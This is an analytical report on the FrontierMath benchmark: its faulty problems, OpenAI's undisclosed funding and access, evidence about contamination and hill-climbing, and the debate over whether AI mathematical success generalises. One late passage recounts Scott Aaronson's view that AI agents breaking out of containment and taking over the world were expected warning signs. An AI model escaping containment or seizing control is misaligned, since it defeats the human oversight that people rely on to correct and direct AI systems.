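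On 12 June Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The 147 problems with errors made up 42% of the original set, about eight times the 2024 estimate of 1 in 20. Version 2 has 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

The public examples show how reviewers can miss such mistakes. One, a question about prime numbers, contained a formula that made no sense. The question had been online for four months before *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reported the error. The matrix problem described above also has a flaw, which is easy to miss if you know the intended solution. Taken literally, its rule for "other" pairs also covers *A*₂ and *A*₁ in that order, which would make them commute. All four matrices would then have to be equal, and the answer would be 1,001.

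The corrections changed some scores a lot. GPT-5.5 scored 35% on the old Tier 4 and 73% on the new one. If the two runs are comparable, errors in the benchmark accounted for 38 of the 65 points the model originally missed, or 58%.

The two scores may not be perfectly comparable. On the private problems, 35% corresponds to 17 of 48 and 73% to 30 of 41. Removing seven problems that the model had failed would raise its score only to 41%. If it had also failed all 12 of the corrected problems before and then solved them all, it would have 29 correct answers, one fewer than it got. If each score comes from a single run, at least one more success must come from chance or a change in the test conditions. GPT-5.5 had also helped to look for the errors. It would naturally flag a wrong stored answer that disagreed with its own, but not one that matched its own mistake. The mathematicians could reject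 its false alarms more easily than they could find errors that neither model had flagged. Neither the differences between runs nor GPT-5.5's role in the search comes close to explaining a rise of 38 points.

Some earlier claims about what models could not do now look much weaker. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* drew on 127 runs of various models, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025 at least one run had solved 57% of the problems. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%, so the unsolved 43% probably overstated the models' limits. By the same rough calculation, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% in March 2026 was about three-quarters of the highest possible score.

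The audit also makes recent progress look faster than it was. In the table, the Tier 4 record rises from 48% in May 2026 to 88% a month or two later, but much of that jump came from the new version, since the same change had raised GPT-5.5's score by 38 points. Models had already made part of this progress in 2025 and early 2026, when faulty problems hid it. The rise since 2024 is still real, because adjusting the first scores for a third of the problems being faulty raises them only from under 2% to under 3%.

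### Right answers without a full argument

Contributors differed in how seriously they took the rule against guessable answers. One of them, commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, had treated it as a critical constraint and thought the problems varied greatly in how easy their answers were to guess. Litt, another contributor, wrote that he had not fully absorbed the rule.

The "guess" is usually a step that the model hasn't proved. When Tier 4 opened, models had solved a total of three of its problems across all runs, and 量子位 reports that these solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified.

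A model could solve another of Epoch AI's public examples, of medium difficulty, in this way. The problem gives a rule that produces each term of a sequence from the previous four. It asks for the smallest prime *p* that leaves remainder 4 on division by 7 and for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the *p*-adic integers, a number system in which two whole numbers are close together when a high power of *p* divides their difference. If a model guesses, without proof, that a certain polynomial attached to the rule must reduce to (*x* − 1)⁴ when only remainders modulo *p* count, comparing coefficients shows that *p* must divide both 370,639,958 and 198,130,309,621. Their greatest common factor is 9,811, which is a prime of the required kind and the right answer. A large part of the official solution's proof explains why the sequence cannot be extended for other primes, and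 a model can skip that part and still get the right answer.

Models can also take legitimate shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The rules allow models to look up papers, and a researcher would be glad to find one like this, but the success is little evidence of whether the model could have done the work it skipped.

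Other evidence suggests that models often do solve the problem they are given. A misprint in one of the public problems changed its correct answer, and several models gave the new answer, which they could not have done by remembering the stored one. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts but that GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

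### What a final answer cannot test

In early 2025 a model could do well on FrontierMath and still be poor at proofs. When OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, Glazer expected it to "crush the IMO". *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* then found that o3-mini, which had a reported score of 32%, did somewhat worse on Hungarian school competitions than the author had in ninth grade. The author had helped select competition problems and knew how hard it is to write a creative one with a numerical answer. Glazer replied that OpenAI's high-scoring runs had used far more reasoning than the public could buy, and that with that much the model was fairly good at catching its own mistakes. The medals a few months later showed that models could learn to write proofs, which nobody could have inferred from a FrontierMath score.

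By October 2026, proofs were much less of an obstacle. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, had 30 experts grade full written solutions to ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and the experts judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. Grading full solutions can therefore reveal faults, such as a failure to credit earlier work, that checking against a stored answer would miss. The gap between seven out of ten and 98% does not measure how hard it is to write proofs, because the problems were different.

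Like a student at the olympiad, a model taking FrontierMath never has to choose a question or manage a project that lasts for months. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* that its tests also provided little evidence about whether a model can make interesting conjectures, generalise known results or apply a technique from one field to a seemingly unrelated one. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra settled, with proofs in Lean, 3% of the 68 open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) had selected in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

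## OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. By late January 2025, the public had learned about the funding, and also that OpenAI owned all the problems and could see most of them. The dispute that followed mixed three questions with different answers: whether Epoch AI had treated its contributors fairly, whether OpenAI's access had inflated its models' scores, and whether the benchmark could still inform forecasts.

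### From the release to the apology

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November release but received it only shortly before OpenAI's next big announcement.

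That announcement came on 20 December, when OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 and reported that it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI posted a fifth version of its paper the same day, with a footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Readers could not tell from the footnote that OpenAI had access to the problems or owned them.

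In mid-January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the online forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who had supplied the problems did not know about OpenAI's role, and that nobody had told them even after 20 December. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in reply. He acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said that the contract had kept Epoch AI from disclosing this. Epoch AI published its fuller clarification later that month.

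The press covered the story within days. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who described OpenAI's presentation of o3 with those two adjectives. Marcus wanted the company to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI and say whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly.

### What OpenAI owned and what it could see

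OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. According to the clarification, it had the statements and solutions for all but a planned set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors could not get the same access just by asking Epoch AI.

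The set of 50 was the holdout set, which would let Epoch AI check OpenAI's models against solutions that no developer had. In his apology, Besiroglu wrote of an "unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set that enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but the set was unfinished. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch AI was still developing it, and the clarification confirmed this. The set would also not be entirely unseen, since OpenAI was to get the questions.

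In March 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, but not the other 53. In Tier 4, OpenAI had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20. The Tier 4 arrangement is a much better safeguard, because a company that has a problem without its solution can still pay a mathematician to solve it, or run a strong model many times and take the most common answer.

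Besiroglu also cited a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the materials in training. Several LessWrong readers asked why it wasn't in writing. A contributing mathematician replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because outsiders would struggle to check it and developers often fail to notice that they are training on test data.

As Besiroglu described it, the agreement also did not cover using the problems to choose between versions of a model. A developer might test ten equally good versions on the benchmark and announce the best score. If chance moves each score by about 3 points, the announced score will be 4 or 5 points too high on average, even if no version was trained on the problems. Repeating this practice, often called hill-climbing, over many design decisions can also steer a research programme towards the kinds of problem in the benchmark.

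Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". McAleese said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. The contractor, who had passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI used the problems for validation, accepted that the report was misleading if McAleese was right. Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm McAleese's denial, but it is specific, and it covers both training on the problems and hill-climbing, which means repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its benchmark score.

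### Whether Epoch AI treated its contributors fairly

Epoch AI had contributors sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or put them in shared online editors. According to the contractor, most people assumed from this that only Epoch AI would have the problems and run the tests. That was an easy assumption to make, since these precautions would have little point if an AI company was going to receive the problems.

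Some contributors might have refused if they had known about OpenAI's funding. A mathematician who worries about the speed of AI development may be happy to help the public measure it but unwilling to give a leading developer a better tool for its own research. The contractor also complained that many people will work for less money for a non-profit than for OpenAI.

Epoch AI's contract partly explains its silence, because it barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI before December. But Epoch AI concedes in its clarification that the contract never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, which it told some of them but not others. The contract also doesn't explain why contributors had to wait for a complaint on a public forum after OpenAI had given its permission. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch AI should have insisted on openness when it negotiated the contract,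 "particularly with the mathematicians creating the problems". One LessWrong commenter suggested that the people who recruited the mathematicians may not have known or thought about the terms. That is quite possible, and would make the failure careless rather than deliberate, but it would still have left the contributors just as poorly informed.

People disagreed about how much harm this did. One commenter asked why a few hundred problems mattered to a company that had a vast supply of hard ones to train on. Others answered that good tests are scarcer than training problems, and that a developer who can run a test at will can try many small experimental models and see which changes help. Another thought that informing the public about AI's progress was worth accelerating that progress somewhat. These views are all defensible, but the complaint was right that contributors should have had the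 chance to choose between them before handing over their problems.

### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported o3's result accurately, and he saw no reason for the company to lie about its internal tests. But he added that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

Epoch AI published a test of o3 on 18 April 2025, soon after the model's release. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported a score of about 10%. The model, the amount of computation and the set of problems had all changed since the earlier score of 25%, so the drop may not mean that the first score was inflated.

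ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the best evidence about the model. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, had itself tested the December version of o3. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that it used less test-time compute. The December version had scored 76% on the puzzles, or 88% with nearly unlimited compute. The released model scored at most 53%, counting only runs that were sufficiently complete.

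ARC Prize measured this drop in its own tests, so the evidence for it does not depend on OpenAI's claims. However, some of the December model's lead may have come from practice on similar puzzles. OpenAI said that it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in that model's training and had not trained the released model on it directly.

Computation probably accounts for much of the difference on FrontierMath. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said when presenting o3 that it scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI tested it under a token limit that it raised in November 2025. The gap was similar for the smaller model o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. Glazer, who had the records of OpenAI's o3-mini run, did not know exactly why it scored higher, but listed extra computation, tools, scaffolding and majority voting as possible reasons.

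The change of problem sets can explain some of the fall from 25% to 10%, but not most of it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had tested o3 on a November 2024 version with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used the 290 private problems of a February 2025 version. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. Even if the larger set includes all 180 older problems and all 29 correct answers were to those problems, the released o3 would have scored 16% on the older set, still well short of 25%.

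A weaker model with less computation is enough to explain the lower score, and nothing in the comparison suggests cheating. The model that Epoch AI could test in April was not the one that had earned the 25%, so the independent check that Glazer had promised could neither confirm nor refute that score.

### Shared and held-out problems

Later OpenAI models provide a more direct test. If access to the solutions helped, a model should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had ("shared" in the table) than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI published this comparison for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

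| OpenAI model | Problems | Solved, shared | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Access is very unlikely to have made them worse at the problems OpenAI had seen, so the held-out problems were probably easier. The three results are also not fully independent, because the models were tested on the same 48 problems and tend to solve the same ones. The results are good evidence against a large advantage from access, but an easier holdout set could hide a small one.

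On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the problems shared with OpenAI than on the held-out ones, as a sceptic would predict. With only 53 held-out problems, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in six, and Epoch AI found the gap statistically insignificant. But by a standard calculation, the data are compatible with anything from no advantage to one of about 25 points on the shared problems. If the whole gap came from access, GPT-5.4 Pro would have scored about 42% overall without it, rather than 50%.

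Wholesale memorisation is easier to rule out. A model that had memorised every shared solution would have scored at least 82% on Tiers 1–3 and 58% on Tier 4, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% and 38%. Memorised answers would also have lowered a model's score when Epoch AI corrected the many faulty problems in June 2026, yet GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 doubled.

However, the held-out problems cannot be used to detect hill-climbing. If a developer uses the shared problems to choose its training methods, its model will improve on the held-out problems too. One contributor, commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, thought it likely that OpenAI was doing this at least indirectly. The resulting scores would accurately reflect the model's performance on FrontierMath but overstate its ability in the rest of mathematics.

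### Rivals without access

Comparing companies helps with this problem, because OpenAI's access was exclusive. If the access had raised OpenAI's scores by 20 points, whether through memorised answers or hill-climbing, its models should have scored about 20 points higher than equally capable rivals.

OpenAI's rivals did not stay far behind on FrontierMath. In Epoch AI's tests on Tiers 1–3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10%, and its successor Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in late 2025. Part of that rise may come from a larger token limit that Epoch AI had introduced, though Epoch AI also marked ten of Gemini 3 Pro's problems wrong because of technical failures. OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, released at about the same time, which is within the margin of error of Gemini 3 Pro's score. On Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro had solved one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. By mid-2026, Anthropic's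 Claude Fable 5 was ahead on the corrected Tier 4, with 88% against 73% for GPT-5.5.

When Epoch AI tests a model hosted by the company that made it, that company could in principle recover the questions from its logs. For data security, Epoch AI ran one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, through another company's servers. But the logs would contain only the questions and the model's attempts, not the official solutions that OpenAI had.

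The rivals' scores therefore make it unlikely that privileged access explains the general rise. They are less useful for judging the December 2024 announcement, because no rival was near 25% at the time. They are also irrelevant to the contributors' complaint that they had not known whom they were working for, which would hold even if OpenAI had never looked at the problems.

### Whether forecasters could still use the benchmark

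Forecasters mainly need scores that one tester has measured in roughly the same way over time. Epoch AI's own tests provide such scores for many companies' models, though some settings, such as the token limit, have changed. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global trends, uses Epoch AI's evaluations for its FrontierMath chart. Epoch AI also included the benchmark in its projections of what AI will be able to do in 2030.

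Scores that developers measure themselves need more care. Anyone who expected the released o3 to match the 25% score was badly misled. The score was a much better early sign of where models were heading, since GPT-5 scored 24.8% in Epoch AI's test the following summer and Gemini 3 Pro passed that level before the end of 2025. Even the least favourable reading of the holdout results lowers GPT-5.4 Pro's score by less than the faulty problems did, and those faults had nothing to do with who funded the benchmark.

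OpenAI's ownership also makes forecasting harder, as the same contributor pointed out. Once every leading model can solve a problem, publishing it would show outsiders what kind of mathematics the models have mastered. Epoch AI presumably cannot publish problems that OpenAI owns. People who want to know what a rise from 30% to 60% means in practice have only a dozen public examples to study.

### How Epoch AI funded and shared later sets

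OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4. This time Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about the funding and data access before they took part, and it held back a larger share of the problems. The documentation for the corrected version of June 2026 states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset. Epoch AI has also disclosed smaller payments. xAI paid for the evaluation of its model Grok 4 in July 2025 and provided computing credits. Epoch AI did not sign a non-disclosure agreement. It published a Tier 4 score of 2% and noted that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems.

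Epoch AI also changed the ownership arrangement for its collection of unsolved problems, which it alone owns. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot with a grant, which Epoch AI disclosed at the top of the announcement. Nobody knows the answers, so no answer key can leak, but a developer would still benefit from the programs that check proposed solutions. Epoch AI sells access to these programs and has promised to offer every buyer the same terms and never to sell exclusive access. A buyer whose model solves a problem must inform Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was the only customer when the full collection appeared in July 2026.

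Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Each model gets a budget of $300 per problem. Epoch AI published the problems and the code for running the test, so almost nothing is left to keep private. Any company can practise on the problems, but none could have had the solutions at the start. This protection will weaken as people and models solve the problems and the proofs enter training data. Epoch AI therefore plans to compare models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended.

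## The case that the results show general ability

Noam Brown of OpenAI called his company's gold-medal score "even more significant than the headline" because of how the model achieved it. If a model matched gifted students using methods that also suit other hard problems, those methods might soon work on problems far more important than olympiad ones. A chess program, by contrast, can beat the world champion and be useless for anything else. People who hold the general-ability view make four claims about July 2025: the methods were general, models were completing increasingly long tasks, the model could detect when it had failed, and two companies succeeded at the same time with different approaches.

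### A model not built for the contest

Brown had worked on AI for poker, and both he and Alexander Wei had worked on AI for the board game Diplomacy. Such projects take years and produce a program that does little else. Brown wrote, in a thread that Willison reproduces, that the olympiad model was instead a general reasoning model with new experimental techniques. Their colleague Jerry Tworek wrote that OpenAI had done "very little IMO-specific work" and just kept training general models.

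In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu, the core of the team, said they had combined reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, hours of thinking per problem, and many parallel lines of work. The ideas began to come together about six months earlier, and the final push took about two months. Three people could hardly have built a specialised system like the Diplomacy one in that time, although they relied heavily on OpenAI's larger training teams. They also chose prose over Lean for generality, since Wei thought informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than anyone can formalise.

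In August 2025 OpenAI entered several general-purpose models in the online track of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and only five of the 330 human contestants did better. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025), Brown said that the best of these models was the one OpenAI had used for the mathematical olympiad, unmodified. A year earlier, OpenAI had finished in the 49th percentile with a heavily fine-tuned model and a hand-built testing strategy.

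In September, OpenAI's general-purpose models solved all 12 problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved 11. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said that the company had not trained any model specifically for the contest (quoted in Willison, 2025). These results are good evidence that the methods work outside mathematics, but competitive programming is a neighbouring field, and a computer can mark the answers.

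A general method is also different from a general ability. A good way of teaching languages may work equally well for French and Japanese, but a student who has learned only French still can't speak Japanese. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Wei replied that the team had focused on general reinforcement learning techniques and was excited to use them in other domains. Brown said that building them into OpenAI's other models would take time. Neither said that skill in mathematics had spread to other domains by itself.

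Gary Marcus objected in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen direct evidence that OpenAI's model was more general than DeepMind's 2024 system. A year later, general-purpose models that anyone could use were getting perfect or near-perfect olympiad scores, so the contest did not require a specialised system.

### From a tenth of a minute to a hundred minutes

Wei ranked mathematics tests by how long one problem takes the best humans, and pointed out that models had advanced from the shortest to the longest in a few years. In the interview he extended the list to research, estimating that a breakthrough takes about 1,500 hours, or a year's work, and that the hardest open problems take tens or hundreds of thousands of hours.

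| Task | Human time | Tenfold steps from an IMO problem |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-8K problem | 0.1 minutes | 3 below |
| MATH problem | 1 minute | 2 below |
| AIME problem | 10 minutes | 1 below |
| IMO problem | 100 minutes | 0 |
| A year of research | 90,000 minutes (1,500 hours) | 3.0 above |
| One of the hardest open problems | 6 million minutes (100,000 hours) | 4.8 above |

Going from 100 minutes to 90,000 is a 900-fold increase, or about 2.95 factors of ten. On this logarithmic scale, a year of research was about as far from the olympiad as the olympiad was from primary-school word problems.

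Wei and Hsu remembered GSM-8K as a standard test about two years earlier, so the first three steps took roughly eight months each. At that pace, models would reach year-long research in mid-2027. If each new step took twice as long as the one before, they would get there in late 2034, and if each took half as long, in early 2026. We can't tell which of these is right from four tests that Wei chose after the event.

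Zvi Mowshowitz expected the steps to longer problems to get easier. He wrote that a system able to handle a million-minute problem could probably handle a billion-minute one without any fundamental change. One reason is that a project of a few days already requires planning, keeping notes and abandoning dead ends, so a system that can do all of this may need only more time to finish a project of several months.

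Wei was more cautious and spoke of a "very intimidating gap" between contests and research. His own model's result shows one weakness of measuring difficulty in minutes. His scale puts all six olympiad problems at the same level, but the model solved five and failed on the sixth after using what Hsu called "a lot of compute". Wei thought hard combinatorics problems like this one often need a leap of insight, while models are better at problems that need many small steps. Extra time helps with small steps, but it may do little to help a model find the key idea.

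Brown pointed out that a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes that long to test. A laboratory could therefore run only five such tests one after another in a year, compared with more than 5,000 tests of an hour and a half. This would be less of an obstacle if models did the same work much faster than people, as NVIDIA's system did on four problems at the 2026 olympiad.

AI progress in mathematics was faster than even the constant pace. Wei said in the interview that the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, were "still very far away". At eight months per step, models would have reached 100,000-hour problems in about September 2028, but AI settled one of the Millennium problems in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November. This comparison is generous to AI, because people did part of the work. The solution of the first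 problem, on the equations of fluid flow, built on an approach by two human mathematicians, as Aaronson notes, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude for months on the second. Even so, AI contributed to such results sooner than Wei had expected.

### Knowing when it had failed

Long projects are vulnerable to mistakes that nobody notices. If a year of research consisted of 900 stretches of 100 minutes, and every stretch had to succeed, a model that failed on one in six, as OpenAI's model did on the olympiad problems, would have essentially no chance of finishing. To have an even chance, it would have to fail only about once in 1,300 stretches. But if it still failed on one attempt in six and could recognise its failures and retry until it succeeded, it would have about an even chance as long as it missed no more than one failure in 250. Real research can survive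 more failures than this, since not every step matters, but the calculation shows why people cared so much about problem 6.

On that problem the model returned "No answer". Wei had seen similar behaviour during development and called it one of the early signs that had excited the team. Brown said that professors who used earlier reasoning models had complained of convincing but wrong answers, which they had to check line by line for errors such as a reversed inequality. He also described a Stanford mathematician who sent him the same hard problem after every release. He said the new model still couldn't solve it but, for the first time, recognised this.

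This is encouraging but very thin evidence. At the olympiad the model accepted five of its solutions and rejected one, and was right each time. A model that judged correctly only 61% of the time would still get all six right about one time in twenty, so the six problems can't show that the model is anywhere near reliable enough for a year of work. Brown claimed only that it admits ignorance "at least more frequently". OpenAI did not describe its set-up, so outsiders also can't tell how much of the checking the model did and how much the surrounding system did.

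Researchers also have to learn from their failures, not just recognise them. After leaving OpenAI, Tworek said in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that there is no very good mechanism for a model to update its knowledge when it fails, and that he would not call a model AGI (artificial general intelligence) until it could get itself unstuck. His criticism carries some weight because he helped to build these models and had praised the olympiad result. The Decoder reports that he still thought AGI possible by 2029, with continuous learning as the main approach.

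### Two companies in the same week

Google announced its 35 points two days after OpenAI's announcement. Brown took the parallel success as a sign of how fast AI was progressing, and the differences between the two approaches as a sign that further research could go in many directions. Two successes make it less likely that either result depended on a lucky trick or an unusually favourable set-up, and less likely that a single obstacle would stop progress.

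The two companies' methods were fairly similar, though. Both trained large language models by reinforcement learning and used parallel computation, but Google had also prepared its model for the contest. Both models solved the same five problems and failed on problem 6, which isn't surprising because, as Willison notes, only six of the 630 students got full marks on it. The double success is strong evidence that language models in general could write olympiad proofs in 2025. It is almost no evidence about other kinds of research, because both companies were tested on the same mathematics exam.

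### From the contest to short timelines

The four claims combine into one argument. Reinforcement learning now works on tasks that are hard to verify, and most research is hard to verify. The length of the tasks that models can complete is growing about tenfold every eight months, and at that rate they will be able to do a year of research within a few years. Models are learning to catch their own mistakes, so errors need not ruin long projects, and several companies know how to train such models. Since AI research is also research, models that can do it would speed up later progress.

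The argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to research in general. All its evidence comes from contests, so it needs other evidence that the same methods work where judging an attempt is slow, expensive or impossible. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* said that the hard-to-verify tasks worth watching were those in which an AI acts in the real world, and that proofs were no evidence about these. The OpenAI team accepted part of this. Asked about the physics olympiad, which includes an experiment, Hsu joked that they would "need to solve robotics first". Brown agreed that inventing good questions was still a challenge but saw no fundamental barrier to it.

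Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argues for a narrower kind of generalization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. This argument requires mathematics to resemble machine-learning research, where a laboratory can measure whether a new model is better than the old one, rather than biology or history. This resemblance is much easier to believe, though experiments on large models cost far more than checking a proof, and a good score on a test doesn't guarantee a better model.

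In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) observes that AI companies were paying for special training environments to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. A company would have little reason to teach these skills in advance if it expected its models to learn them on the job, or expected to automate AI research soon. The argument is suggestive, but a company may also want a product to sell in the meantime.

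### What the witnesses left out

Most of the testimony that the model's ability is general comes from people who worked for the company that built it and stood to gain if customers and investors believed them. The podcast interview wasn't adversarial either. Huang recalled Sam Altman pitching OpenAI to Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, in 2021 with an IMO gold medal on his slides.

The team did not say how it rewarded proofs in training, how much computation the model used or how many copies worked in parallel. Brown said they probably couldn't go into much detail about the techniques. The reward method is the most important omission. If training depended on reference solutions or on experts marking thousands of proofs, extending the method to another field would require the equivalent there, which some fields lack.

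Still, the team volunteered a good deal of information that did not help its case. Wei called the style of the proofs "a little atrocious" and described research as intimidatingly far away. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was unlikely to be lying outright because later models would have exposed it, and the public models of 2026 did have the ability OpenAI had described. But he wrote that the result might not transfer all that well to other contexts.

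### When a standard moves

By September 2026, Scott Aaronson thought that nobody needed to extrapolate any more. In the post where he accused sceptics of a shell game, he recalls that twenty years earlier even his most conservative colleagues in computer science would have expected warning signs before AI took over the world. AI agents would break out of containment, for example, or AI would solve Millennium problems, and that would be the time to panic. Aaronson thinks these signs have arrived. He asks whether his earlier self, shown the news of 2026, would have agreed that it looked like the start of a singularity, a runaway acceleration driven by AI. He answers "yes, absolutely", and says that the answer can't be taken back.

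Mowshowitz had described the same habit in July 2025. People say that AI can do one group of tasks but that another group is different in kind. When AI does a task from the second group, they decide it belonged in the first group all along and keep believing in the division.

Under the 2006 standard, AI would solve great mathematical problems before it took over the world, and a takeover would be near once it had solved them. The second claim does not follow from the first, and it holds only if a system without general ability would be unlikely to solve such problems. That seemed obvious in 2006, but people can reasonably change their minds if they see systems that are brilliant at mathematics and poor at ordinary work.

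Patel gives the best defence of changing one's mind in this way. He writes that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, and he concluded that there was more to intelligence and work than he had realised. He admits his mistake, and points out that companies would have paid vastly more for models that could do the work. He also says that his old definition of AGI, which current models come close to meeting and in many ways surpass, was too narrow. He now uses something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge jobs. He has moved his standard, but he says so openly, and the new one is clear enough to test. However, he expects to keep finding further obstacles, and a forecaster who always expects another will be slow to notice when none are left.

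*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an amazing feat that did not generalise to much else. Marcus also says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on formal verification would help mathematics more than other fields. If so, he has not moved his standard on the main point. But he also complains that the proof is 250,000 pages long and "hardly elegant", and he does not say that he had asked for elegance beforehand. An inelegant proof would still show that a system could find it.

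The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, suggest that the flood of formal proofs may lead mathematicians to "articulate a new ideal", based on whether people can understand a proof. They have a serious point about the purpose of mathematics, and intelligible proofs were the norm long before AI. But their point doesn't address what AI can do. Nor does the complaint that the new theorems have no practical use, since AI's ability to prove a great theorem doesn't depend on whether the theorem is useful. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, agreed that he knew of no direct applications for OpenAI's October results, but replied that people often find applications for mathematical ideas later.

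Even a justified change of standard should affect a person's timelines. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, the night before the Riemann news, someone at dinner asked whether such a proof was still several years away. The forecast on the site Metaculus was 2035, though Mowshowitz cautions that many of its forecasters do not update their numbers often. A sceptic can argue that mathematics was always a poor guide to other work. But a sceptic who also expected the proof to take another decade was wrong about the speed of AI progress, and needs a reason to think the same mistake does not affect their forecasts for other fields.

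## The case that mathematics is a narrow, easily rewarded field

Sceptics who underestimated AI in mathematics can reply that mathematics was always the most likely field for such a surprise, because it offers endless practice with a clear standard of success, and most work does not. People who hold this view also argue that the companies have disclosed too little about their methods to justify expecting those methods to work in other fields, that winning contests is a different skill from doing research, and that even great theorems have little bearing on most of science and the economy. These arguments rest on different evidence and imply different expectations of how well AI should do at mathematics.

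### Endless practice

Reinforcement learning needs problems to attempt and an easy way to tell good attempts from bad ones. On this basis, Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, thinks it plausible that for several years around 2030 AI will be vastly superhuman at mathematics and still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. He makes this argument in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, an essay he wrote after the 2025 medals. To meet his standard for "vastly superhuman", a system must return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours whenever a human mathematician could find an informal proof in about ten years.

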